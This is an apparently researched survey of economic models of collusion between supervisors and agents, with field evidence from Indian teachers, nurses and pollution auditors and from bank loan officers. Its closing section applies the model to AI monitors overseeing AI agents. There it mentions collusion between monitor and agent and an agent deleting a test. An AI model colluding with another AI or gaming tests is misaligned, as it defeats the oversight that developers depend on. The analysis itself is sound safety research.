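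Baliga's supervisor also never makes a mistake, since he learns either the truth or nothing. Cont relaxes this assumption in a model where the agent can also vary his effort, and again uses matching reports. Soft evidence is then as good as hard evidence only if the supervisor's information is never wrong, because mistakes make more lies possible. If the supervisor never errs, nobody would believe a report of low productivity for a plainly productive agent, so he and the agent can only pretend that he saw nothing. If he sometimes errs, such a report could be an honest mistake, and it is also the one that earns a productive agent the most.

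If the supervisor errs often enough, he is not worth employing even for free. In Cont's model this happens when at most 1/(2 − k) of his findings are correct, where k is the fraction of a bribe that reaches him. This limit is two thirds when half of the bribe reaches him, and it rises to 1 when all of it does, so in that case a supervisor who makes any mistakes is useless.

### An agent who keeps a secret

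In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) assume that the supervisor and agent can sign a secret, binding contract and that bribes lose no value in transfer. The obstacle to collusion is that the supervisor doesn't know the agent's cost and has only a signal that suggests whether it is low or high. The agent sees this signal too and knows his true cost.

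If the supervisor knew as much as the agent, his reports would be useless. Whatever payments the principal offered, the two would choose the report that brought them the largest total income, regardless of the supervisor's signal. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues thus confirm Tirole's claim when the supervisor and agent share all their information and can pay each other without loss.

A made-up example shows why the result changes when the agent privately knows his cost. Suppose that low and high costs are equally likely and that the supervisor's signal is right three times in four. If the supervisor reports that the cost is probably low, the principal will order less from an agent who claims it is high, so a low-cost agent gains less by pretending. If that report reduces a low-cost agent's profit by 2, he would pay the supervisor up to 2 to report that the cost is probably high instead.

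The principal can respond by offering the supervisor a bet. If the supervisor reports that the agent's cost is probably low, he wins 2 if it is low and loses 6 if it is high. The principal can settle the bet by looking at output, because low-cost agents choose to produce more. For a supervisor who really saw the low-cost signal, the odds are three to one that the cost is low, so the bet is worth zero on average and a risk-neutral supervisor will take it. It also pays him 2 in exactly the case where the agent would have offered him 2. A supervisor who saw the opposite signal would lose 4 on average, so he would decline the bet.

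The supervisor might try to keep the bet's winnings and avoid its losses by arranging with the agent to report "probably low" when the agent's cost is low and "probably high" when it is high. But he has to ask the agent what the cost is. Under this arrangement, a low-cost agent who claims a high cost gains 2 more than he did before, so the supervisor has to pay him an extra 2 to tell the truth. The supervisor would avoid a loss of 6 one time in four and pay an extra 2 three times in four. Both average 1.5, so the arrangement gains him nothing. If he already knew the agent's cost, he would not have to pay for the truth, and the two could avoid the loss every time.

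With a risk-neutral supervisor, the principal therefore does as well as if he saw the signal himself. A risk-averse supervisor wants extra pay for accepting the bet, so the principal reduces the stakes by using the signal less. As the supervisor's risk aversion grows without limit, the principal's use of the signal falls to zero. The same happens to unwelcome findings in the 1986 model with hard evidence.

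A bet can also get rid of unwanted equilibria like the silent one in Baliga's contract. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues offer a supervisor who contradicts the agent a bet worth taking only if he is telling the truth. This would not work in Baliga's model, where the supervisor never has to pay anything and so would accept any bet. The principal can instead contract only with the supervisor, who then hires the agent. The agent then makes no report to the principal, so the supervisor and agent cannot settle into an unwanted pair of reports. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that in their model this arrangement gives the principal the same profit as the best contract with both.

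### Why a better-informed supervisor can be worth less

In this model, the supervisor is most valuable when his information is good but not perfect. If his signal is right only half of the time, it carries no information. If it is always right, the agent can hide nothing from the supervisor, and the two act like a single firm that knows its own cost. The principal earns what he would earn without a supervisor at both extremes, and more in between.

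As the signal improves, the principal learns more from an honest report but has to pay more to secure one. When the signal is right three times in four, the supervisor can win 2 or lose 6. If it were right 99 times in 100 and the prize were still 2, the fair penalty would be 198. A risk-averse supervisor would want substantial extra pay to accept even a 1% chance of losing that much. The principal therefore has to lower the stakes by using the signal less, and eventually he loses more by doing this than he gains from the better signal.

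Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the principal's profit falls ever more steeply as the supervisor's signal approaches perfection, until the slope is infinite. Leaving a perfectly informed supervisor in slight doubt would therefore raise profit a lot. The decline depends on the supervisor's dislike of risk. A risk-neutral supervisor with enough money to pay the penalty would accept even the last bet, and his value would keep rising until the signal became perfect.

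### Choosing what the supervisor learns

If too much knowledge makes a supervisor useless, the principal may want to control what the supervisor learns. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer 2020) gives an example in which this solves the problem completely, even though bribes pass between supervisor and agent without loss. An agent can make a good at a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. The good is worth between 2 and 3 to the principal, say 2.5. Without a supervisor, the principal does best to offer a price of 1, which only the cheapest agent accepts, and he earns 0.5 on average. If he knew the cost and paid exactly that whenever it was below 2.5, he would earn two thirds on average. With a fully informed supervisor who colludes with the agent, he still cannot earn more than 0.5 on average, because the supervisor will always recommend the highest price the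 principal is willing to pay.

Suppose instead that the supervisor can recognise a cost of 2 but cannot tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 3. The principal lets the supervisor choose the price to offer the agent. If the agent accepts, the supervisor receives 2 minus that price. If the agent refuses, the supervisor pays the principal 1.

| Agent's cost | Supervisor knows | Price he offers | Agent's answer | Supervisor gets | Principal gets |
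|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 | Accepts | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Accepts | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 | Refuses | −1 | 1 |

The principal now earns two thirds on average, which is the entire available gain. The supervisor breaks even after either signal, so he is willing to take part. He has no reason to favour the agent, because they receive 2 in total whenever the agent produces, and a higher price for the agent reduces the supervisor's share. If he offered 2 when the cost could be either 1 or 3, he would earn nothing from the low-cost agent and still have to pay 1 when the high-cost agent refused.

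Asseyer shows how someone in public procurement could be able to distinguish the middle cost from the extremes but not the extremes from each other. Suppose a project consists of two tasks, each of type *a* or type *b*, and each firm specialises in one type. A firm's cost is 1 plus the number of tasks outside its speciality. A mixed project always costs 2, while a project with two tasks of the same type costs 1 or 3, depending on the firm. A procurement officer who sees the project but not the firm's speciality therefore has exactly the information in the example. The buyer should show him the project's details and hide the firm's past performance.

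This only works if the officer has no other way to find out about the firm. Asseyer assumes that the principal can choose the supervisor's information freely and at no cost, but an officer who has dealt with the same firms for years probably knows what each of them is good at.

The supervisor must also be able to bear a loss. In the example, he needs to have at least 1 so that he can pay the principal when the agent refuses. Asseyer proves more generally that a supervisor with no money to lose is of no use to the principal in this model, whatever he knows. If the supervisor has enough money, the principal can obtain the entire gain by letting him deal with the agent. If he has little and the good is very valuable, the principal does better to communicate with the agent as well.

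### A fixed reward for several agents

A principal with several agents can limit collusion by fixing the total reward in advance. Tirole suggested this in 1985 as one reason why organisations often let a supervisor divide a given sum but not decide its size. Suppose a foreman has a bonus of 30 to share among three workers. Each gets 10 whether he rates them all as excellent or all as poor. The workers as a group gain nothing from generous ratings, so they have no reason to reward him for them, and management doesn't need to check whether the ratings are inflated. Tirole's examples are promotions, and grades that readers compare with the average grade the same supervisor gives.

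Tirole credits Sudipto Bhattacharya with a related argument about a principal who assesses the work himself. If no court can observe the results, the principal could save money by calling everyone's work poor. He has no such incentive if he must pay the same total whatever he reports.

Tirole acknowledges that a fixed total doesn't stop favouritism. One worker can still do the foreman a favour and receive 20 at the expense of the other two. Management pays no more than before, but the bonus no longer goes to the worker who earned it, so it gives nobody much reason to work harder. Even an honest division shows only who did better than the others, because the foreman would still hand out the full 30 if all three workers loafed.

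## What changes if evidence can be partly forged, used as a threat, or never gathered?

Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) point out in *Bribery vs. extortion* that a police officer can ignore a drunk driver's tainted blood sample but can't create a clean one alone, though he easily can with the driver's help. Such evidence is hard for the supervisor alone but soft for the supervisor and agent together. The two can forge proof in the agent's favour, and the principal's attempts to prevent this can give the supervisor a reason to threaten an innocent agent.

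### Forging with the agent's help

The auditor in Kofman and Lawarree's model can falsify his report to the shareholders only if the manager cooperates, so the danger is a false report in the manager's favour.

In Kofman and Lawarree's model, the shareholders can reward the auditor for damaging reports, but the harder they punish the manager, the more he will pay the auditor not to file one. If a bribe loses no value in passing from the manager to the auditor, doubling the punishment means doubling the reward. Maximum deterrence is therefore undesirable even when nothing limits the punishment.

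They also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may call for sending in the external auditor at random. The shareholders then pay his fee only some of the time, but any false internal report could still be exposed.

The weak point is the assumption that external auditors never collude. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) drops this assumption and uses two supervisors who would both take a bribe. Suppose the agent would lose 8 if the truth came out, so he can offer each supervisor at most 4. If their reports differ, only the truthful supervisor has evidence to back his. The principal gives him a reward of 5 and gives the liar a punishment worth 5. A supervisor's payoffs are then as follows.

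| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth | 0 | 5 |
| He lies | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 |

Each supervisor does better by telling the truth whatever the other does, so the two can't settle on staying silent as they can under Baliga's contract. The principal also pays no rewards, because the reports never differ. But he has to pay two supervisors and keep them from talking to each other, since both would prefer getting 4 each to getting nothing.

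To save money, the principal could send the second supervisor only sometimes, after the first has reported. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this fails if the principal always or never tells the supervisors who is first. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second, and the agent doesn't know whether the principal has done so. A supervisor who knows he is second can collect the reward for exposing the first, so he demands a larger bribe than the agent can profitably pay after bribing the first supervisor.

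### When the agent wants the evidence shown

Collusion is costly in Tirole's model because the principal needs evidence that the agent wants to hide. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, assumes instead that the supervisor monitors the agent's effort. She shows that the possibility of collusion then costs the principal nothing if the evidence is hard.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor looks for evidence of the agent's productivity, which the agent doesn't choose. If the evidence is about effort instead, the principal can pay the agent only when there is proof of effort, so the agent gains nothing from the supervisor's silence.

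Suppose working costs a risk-neutral agent 10, and when he works, the supervisor can prove it half of the time. The principal pays the agent 20 if there is proof and nothing otherwise. An agent who works receives 10 on average, which just covers his effort, and an agent who shirks receives nothing. The supervisor and the agent have nothing to gain by hiding proof of work, and they can't forge it.

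The supervisor might still threaten to hide the proof unless the agent pays him. But he would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, and Angelucci and Russo (2012) note in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* that a tiny payment for showing the proof is enough to remove the threat.

Kessler concludes that the principal does better to monitor the agent's actions than to audit his private knowledge. But collusion can also be harmless when the evidence concerns private knowledge, if the agent wants to show that evidence. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives an example in which a good is worth 14 to the principal and the agent's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The principal does best to offer 2, which only a low-cost agent accepts, and earns 6 on average. If a supervisor can prove a high cost 60% of the time, the principal can offer 10 in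 those cases, and his average profit rises to 7.2. No high-cost agent would pay to hide that proof. But a low-cost agent would pay up to 8 for a forged one, so in this case the principal does lose if the evidence is soft.

### Threats against an agent who worked

Khalil and colleagues examine what happens to payment for proof that the agent worked when the supervisor and agent can forge that proof together. An agent who works sometimes produces high output, and one who shirks never does. High output therefore proves effort, so the principal sends the supervisor only when output is low. The supervisor then finds proof that the agent worked, proof that he shirked, or nothing.

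A made-up example shows the difficulty. An agent who works produces a high output half of the time, and the supervisor finds out the truth in 80% of the cases he investigates. The agent is risk-averse. His satisfaction is the square root of his pay, minus 10 units if he works.

Without a supervisor, the principal has to pay 400 for a high output, which costs him 200 on average. With an honest supervisor, he can pay about 123 for either a high output or proof of work. Working is now less risky for the agent, and the average cost falls to 111.

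If a corrupt supervisor finds nothing, he and the agent will forge proof of work and share the 123. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor 123 for reporting that he found nothing. But a supervisor who has real proof of work then earns 123 by hiding it and nothing by showing it, so he can demand money from an agent who worked in exchange for showing the proof.

This is extortion, where the supervisor obtains a payment by threatening to hurt the agent with a misreport. Withholding evidence that clears the agent is enough, so he doesn't need to invent an offence. In Tirole's model the threat isn't credible, because the supervisor earns least when he reports nothing. It is credible here because the principal has to reward reports without evidence to prevent forgery. Paying the supervisor another 123 for showing proof of work doesn't help, because he and the agent would then receive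 246 for a forged proof and would forge it again.

The principal can rule out both bribery and extortion by paying the agent as much when the supervisor finds nothing as when the supervisor proves that the agent worked. But a shirker then has a 20% chance of being paid, so the principal has to offer more for a high output. The average cost is 147. In general, this contract is better than having no supervisor only if the supervisor's chance of learning the truth is greater than the chance that work produces a high output.

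Khalil and colleagues show that the principal can do better by tolerating some bribery. The principal pays the agent for proof of work and pays nobody if the supervisor reports finding nothing. When the supervisor does find nothing, he and the agent forge the proof, and he takes part of the agent's pay as a bribe. In the last row of the table, the bribe is assumed to be three quarters of that pay.

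| Arrangement | Agent's pay for high output | Agent's pay for proof of work | What he keeps if the supervisor finds nothing | Average cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 400 | – | – | 200 |
| Honest supervisor | 123 | 123 | 0 | 111 |
| No bribery or extortion | 216 | 78 | 78 | 147 |
| Bribery tolerated | 180 | 88 | 22 | 134 |

The bribe works as a fine for having no proof, and shirkers pay it more often. A shirker has a 20% chance of facing a supervisor who has found nothing, while an agent who works has only a 10% chance, because half of the time his output is high and no supervisor comes. Extortion, by contrast, takes money from an agent exactly when there is proof that he worked, so it discourages work. Khalil and colleagues prove that the principal should never allow it.

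How much the principal saves depends on the size of the bribe. The average cost falls to 122 if the supervisor can take the agent's entire pay, but goes back to 147 if the agent can get the forged proof for almost nothing. Tolerating bribery also fills the principal's files with false proofs of work, which could mislead anyone who later uses them for another purpose.

An honest appeals process would be better, because the principal could then prevent both bribery and extortion by setting large enough penalties for the supervisor. Victims of extortion have a reason to complain, unlike people who gain from a bribe. But Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that officials may dismiss complaints as malicious, and cite tax assessors who extorted taxpayers by setting unrealistically high assessments. A taxpayer could appeal, but this took time and effort, and he might not know the correct tax.

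*Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) gives another reason to tolerate collusion. In the model, a supervisor watches two agents and is sometimes wrong about who worked. If the contract gives both agents good reason to work, evidence that both shirked must be a mistake, and a truthful report would punish them for it. Allowing some collusion can correct such mistakes, but this helps only when the supervisor is moderately accurate. The principal does better to prevent collusion when the supervisor is very accurate or when there is only one agent.

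### Soft evidence about effort

Angelucci and Russo study a supervisor who monitors effort and can report anything, with or without the agent's help. They find that he is useless if he can make deals with the agent only after the work is done. By then he can no longer affect the agent's effort, so he arranges whichever report brings him the most money, regardless of what he saw. This conclusion is harsher than Baliga's because Angelucci and Russo exclude equilibria in which two people tell the truth only because each expects the other to.

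The supervisor becomes useful if he can also make a deal with the agent before work starts. The principal pays both of them when the project succeeds, so the supervisor wants the agent to work. The agent won't work if he expects to lose his pay to extortion, so the supervisor promises not to extort money from him if the agent works.

Suppose working costs the agent 10, and the project succeeds three times in four if he works and one time in four if he shirks. Without a supervisor, the principal has to pay him 20 for a success, or 15 on average. Now suppose a supervisor learns the agent's effort 60% of the time, and half of any bribe is lost. By Angelucci and Russo's formula, the principal can pay the agent about 15.4 and the supervisor about 2.3 for each success, or 13.3 in total on average. The agent will work for less because a supervisor who catches him shirking can take his pay even if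 the project succeeds by luck.

This saving disappears if bribes lose none of their value. It also depends on the supervisor keeping a promise that no court would enforce, though trust or a long working relationship might make him keep it. Angelucci and Russo conclude that the timing of the supervisor's appointment makes no difference if evidence is hard, but that if evidence is soft, the principal should appoint him before the work begins rather than call him in afterwards as an auditor.

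### Paying the supervisor not to look

Hard evidence limits what a supervisor can claim to have found, but it can't make him look for it. Dalton's safety inspectors telephoned before their visits, so they avoided finding violations that they would then have had to hide. An agent can also pay a supervisor in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel call this ex ante collusion, as opposed to an ex post deal to misreport what the supervisor has already found.

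A reward large enough to stop the supervisor from hiding evidence may be too small to make him gather it. In the earlier example from Tirole's 1992 model, the agent's cost was 2 or 10, the supervisor could prove a low cost 60% of the time, and half of any bribe was lost. A reward of 4 was enough to stop him from hiding the proof. Suppose that looking for proof costs him 1.

A low-cost agent who pays the supervisor not to look avoids a 60% chance of losing 8, so the agent will pay up to 4.8, of which the supervisor receives 2.4. The supervisor takes the bribe because he can expect only 1.4 if he refuses and looks (60% of the reward of 4, less the cost of 1). The reward has to rise to about 5.7 before refusing is as profitable, and the principal's expected cost then rises from 8.8 to 9.3.

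The increase in the reward equals the cost of looking divided by the chance of finding something, so it is small when looking costs little and usually succeeds. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore ex ante collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for evidence and the pay for an empty report.

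If the principal pays only for proof of work, an agent who worked wants the supervisor to look for evidence and has no reason to bribe him not to. But a supervisor who finds the search tedious may still skip it, and the agent then goes unpaid for work he did.

### Remedies for each grade of evidence

The best remedy depends on what the evidence is about and how easily someone can forge it, so the table separates hard evidence about effort from hard evidence about productivity or cost.

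| Evidence | What supervisor and agent can do together | Who can be harmed | Remedy in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hideable only, about productivity or cost | Hide proof that the agent dislikes | The principal | Reward the supervisor for that proof, or reduce what the agent gains from hiding it |
| Hideable only, about effort | Hide proof, but without gaining anything | Nobody | Pay the agent only for proof of work |
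| Forgeable with the agent's help | Hide damaging proof or forge favourable proof | The principal, and an agent who worked if the supervisor profits from withholding the proof | Use an outside auditor or a second supervisor, provide honest appeals, or tolerate some bribery |
| Soft | Report anything | The principal, and any agent the supervisor can falsely accuse | Require matching reports, offer the supervisor a bet on a result the principal can see, or pay him when the project succeeds |
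| Never gathered | Agree that the supervisor won't look | The principal | Widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for evidence and for an empty report |

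## What happened when human supervisors' reports were made checkable?

Three field experiments in India and the loan records of a European bank show how people respond when their employer or regulator asks for records instead of taking their word. In all three experiments, checkable records improved behaviour, though in one the improvement lasted only months. But where somebody could still decide whether a record counted or what went into it, cheating tended to shift to those decisions.

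### Photographs of teachers

In the early 2000s, the charity Seva Mandir ran small schools in scattered villages of Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India. Each school had one teacher and about 20 pupils. Teachers were absent 44% of the time, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty (*Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*).

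Seva Mandir gave some teachers a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil had to photograph the teacher with the class at the start and end of each school day. Digital Learning's *Camera schools in India help inreasing teacher attendance* adds that each picture had to include at least eight pupils and the two pictures had to be at least five hours apart. Teachers in ordinary schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, while those with cameras earned 1,000 rupees for 21 days of recorded work and could earn a bonus.

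Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, in *Monitoring Works*, compared 57 randomly chosen schools that had cameras with 56 that did not. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in schools with cameras and 42% of the time in those without. The published version, *Incentives Work* (2012), adds that pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary).

The photographs were hard evidence that the teacher was present at two moments of the day, but they didn't show what he did in the five hours between. He could have turned up for the pictures and neglected the class. Unannounced visitors saw no sign of this. When a school was open, they were as likely to find the teacher teaching in a school with a camera as in one without.

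Seva Mandir paid for proof of work, as the principal does in Kessler's model, so teachers wanted it to receive the evidence. The experiment therefore changed pay and evidence together. To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues estimated a model of how teachers decide whether to go to work. They found that teachers respond strongly to financial incentives, so cameras with a flat salary might have achieved much less.

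Chen and Kremer had earlier studied a Kenyan programme that also offered bonuses for attendance, but relied on headmasters to report whether their preschool teachers came to work. The headmasters awarded the bonuses whether or not the teachers came, and attendance did not improve. Their reports were soft evidence, and they had to keep working with the teachers they reported on. The two programmes differed in many other ways, including the country and the employer, so the contrast is only suggestive.

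### Nurses who had to stamp a register

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a similar scheme that Seva Mandir later tried with government nurses, whom it did not employ. An earlier survey had found the nurses' village health posts, in the same district, closed 56% of the time.

Each nurse in the scheme had to sign a register on the wall of her post three times a day and stamp it with a machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir kept the machine in a locked case with a password. Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 single-nurse posts and used 39 similar posts for comparison. At another 16 posts, which had two nurses, it monitored the second nurse three days a week, with 12 posts for comparison. The district health administration announced that it would dock a nurse's pay for every recorded absence if she missed more than half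 of the monitored days in a month, and suspend her if she did so for a second month.

The researchers checked attendance themselves through unannounced visits. In the single-nurse posts, they found 59% of the monitored nurses at work on Mondays between May and October 2006, compared with 30% of the others. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, it was about 25% for the monitored nurses and 35% for the rest. The second nurses in the larger posts kept up their attendance for longer, but by the end the scheme had no effect on them either.

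The nurses did not do this by forging stamps. In the official record, stamped days fell as real attendance fell, but two other categories grew instead of recorded absences.

One was "machine problems". A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until Seva Mandir had repaired or replaced it, which Seva Mandir could do only if it found her at her post. She could therefore break the machine and stay at home. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall, and nurses told Seva Mandir openly that they would break their machines. In September 2007 Seva Mandir changed the rules so that a nurse had to bring a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

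The other category was "exempt days", which counted as attendance because the nurse was supposedly on official duty elsewhere. Her superiors at the local health centre were meant to verify them, but the officials would not share the centres' own lists with the researchers. The researchers still found that the number of official meetings had not increased. The increase in exempt days came from fieldwork such as surveys and immunisation, where nobody could check whether the nurse had gone. The officials were either giving nurses false excuses or accepting ones the nurses had made up, and Banerjee and colleagues regard the two as essentially equivalent.

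The rules gave an excuse, which was soft evidence, the same value as a stamp, which was hard evidence that the nurse was at her post. The officials who judged the excuses were under pressure from the nurses to end the scheme. Cancelling it would have embarrassed them, since it required nurses to turn up only half of the time, but approving excuses had the same effect. Since everybody had followed the rules on paper, the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anyone.

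The camera scheme used similar technology in the same district, but Seva Mandir employed the teachers and could act on the photographs itself. With the nurses, it could only collect the registers and pass on the results, and the health centres decided whose pay to cut and by how much. J-PAL concludes that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. That is probably too strong, since a regulator in another Indian state kept its discretion over penalties and still got results.

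### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The regulator is the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which oversees about 20,000 factories. Since 1996, the factories most likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the board. The auditor resembles Tirole's supervisor, except that the agent, here the factory, can also hire and fire him.

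*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. It estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors must therefore often have reported figures without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, were audited under new rules, and the rest under the old ones. To find out how much the factories really polluted, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

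Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% of factories above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. This suggests that auditors often wrote down a passing figure without measuring, much as the chemists at Dalton's plant did.

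Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

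Some false reporting remained. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

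### Which of the new rules mattered?

The new rules changed four things, and the researchers introduced the first three together.

| Change | What it was meant to stop | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Factories choosing lenient auditors and dropping strict ones | None |
| A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit | Factories paying for a good report, and auditors skipping measurements to save money | None |
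| Engineers repeated 20% of the measurements, unannounced | Auditors reporting false figures without risk | Tentative |
| Pay depended on accuracy (second year only) | Careless auditors earning as much as accurate ones | Stronger, but not from a random comparison |

Only the last two changes concern whether anyone can check a report. The evidence on repeat measurements comes from the end of the experiment, when the engineers also visited some factories under the old rules. Audit firms became more accurate at those factories if one of their clients had recently been rechecked. At factories under the new rules, a recent recheck made no difference, presumably because the auditors already expected one.

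Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling until accuracy pay started at the beginning of the second year. It then immediately jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. The timing is consistent with accuracy pay causing the jump, but the researchers also reassigned auditors to factories at the start of that year, and they did not introduce accuracy pay at random.

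Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the experiment depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would get more work, and occasional rechecks would do little to offset that. Without rechecks, a factory could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment. The experiment therefore supports combining checkable reports with auditors whose income the factory does not control, but nobody knows how well rechecks would work alone.

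A repeat measurement is also weaker evidence than a cracked piece on the manager's desk. Emissions vary, and the engineers typically came ten days after the auditor, so a difference between two readings does not prove that the auditor lied. But an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the engineers' is probably doing something wrong. The researchers based accuracy pay on average differences, combined across nine pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and those in between 40,000.

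The factories still knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their filters or turn down the boiler that day and give an honest auditor a misleading reading. The researchers think it likely that factories did this more often under the new rules, which would mean that manipulation moved from the auditor's report to the factory's behaviour during the visit.

The board also remained free to decide what to do with the reports. Unlike the health officials in Udaipur, it was willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it had water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the factories, and it reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. That policy probably explains why the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most.

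More frequent inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the researchers' funder, describes preliminary results from a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per factory. The board cited the factories for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that inspections had little effect because several steps still remained before any punishment. This explanation is not entirely convincing, since the same board also decided how to punish factories with bad audits. The inspections may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

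### Loan officers who tried again

A bank can try to remove all discretion by letting a computer decide from numbers. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a large European bank that did this for consumer loans. Their data cover 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

A loan officer entered details such as the customer's income, expenses, assets and debts, and the computer returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the computer rejected the application and the officer could not overrule it. But he could change the details and ask for a new rating as often as he liked. The bank paid him a bonus of up to a quarter of his salary, based mainly on how much he lent, and he lost nothing if the customer failed to repay.

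In one case, a customer with debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900 applied for a loan of 4,000 euros. The computer rated him 12, one grade short of approval. The loan officer raised the recorded income to 1,950 and cut the recorded debts to 10,000, which improved the rating to 11, enough for a loan. He then changed the debts to 19,000, and the application failed again. Finally he put them back to 10,000 and granted the loan.

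Officers asked for more ratings when the first one fell just short of the cut-off. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering the officers' sales targets, and the jump in repeated attempts also moved to 11.

This alone does not prove manipulation, because a conscientious officer might double-check the figures of a customer who narrowly failed. But honest corrections should make the ratings more accurate, and loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, after controlling for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession, and when the officer had lowered the figures for the customer's costs or debts. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating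 Models, and Default Rates* (2020), describes the manipulation as widespread.

The bank's numbers were hard information in the sense used in finance, but many were soft for the bank, because it relied solely on the officer's report of them when it made the loan. It required him to file documents such as a salary certificate, and later checked a random sample of the files. This made income and assets harder to inflate than debts were to understate, because a salary certificate can confirm an income, but it is much harder to document that a customer has no other debts. The computer's rule was strict, so officers turned to manipulating the figures they entered.

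The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application, so they showed the customer with 23,000 euros of debt as having 10,000. One risk-management system stored every attempt, which let the researchers reconstruct the changes. The officers generally did not know about this archive, and the bank's risk managers had rarely looked at it. A quick search for debts that fell by half within minutes would have given the risk managers a list of files to check, although it could not have shown which figure was true.

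Another way to check a loan officer is to let a colleague take over his borrowers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that regularly did this. Its officers tended not to report bad news about a borrower if it reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected to hand the borrower over, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. An officer's career suffered less if he reported a problem himself than if his successor discovered it.

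## How far does the collusion model fit an AI that monitors another AI?

The auditors, nurses and loan officers in these studies had pay at stake and people they wanted to please, and Tirole's proofs concern people who weigh wages against favours. An AI monitor draws no salary and can't take a job at the firm it inspects, so his results apply to it only by analogy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly classifies the safeguards people use against collusion and matches them with measures for groups of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that many proposals for making AI safe, including oversight schemes, implicitly involve several AI systems, and calls for research into which proposals are most vulnerable to collusion.

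### Matching the parts

| Tirole's model | AI monitoring | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company that develops or operates the agent | Good, but it also builds or chooses the supervisor |
| Agent | The monitored AI system | Good for the role, but its preferences are unknown |
| Supervisor | The AI monitor | The same |
| What the supervisor sees | The transcript | The principal usually has it too |
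| Report | A flag, a suspicion score or silence | Good |
| Supervisor's wage | Reward in training, and selection between monitors | Loose |
| Bribe | Nothing obvious | Poor |

The principal in Tirole's model cannot see what the supervisor saw, but a company that runs coding agents can usually see what its monitor saw. The monitor can therefore give the company hard evidence just by telling it where to look.

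The monitor's evidence is also the kind that makes collusion a problem for the principal. In Kessler's model, the principal avoids this problem by paying the agent only for proof of work. But no single line of a transcript can prove that a coding agent did nothing wrong, though one can prove that it deleted a test. A monitor therefore looks mostly for evidence against the agent, the kind Tirole's supervisor has when productivity is high.

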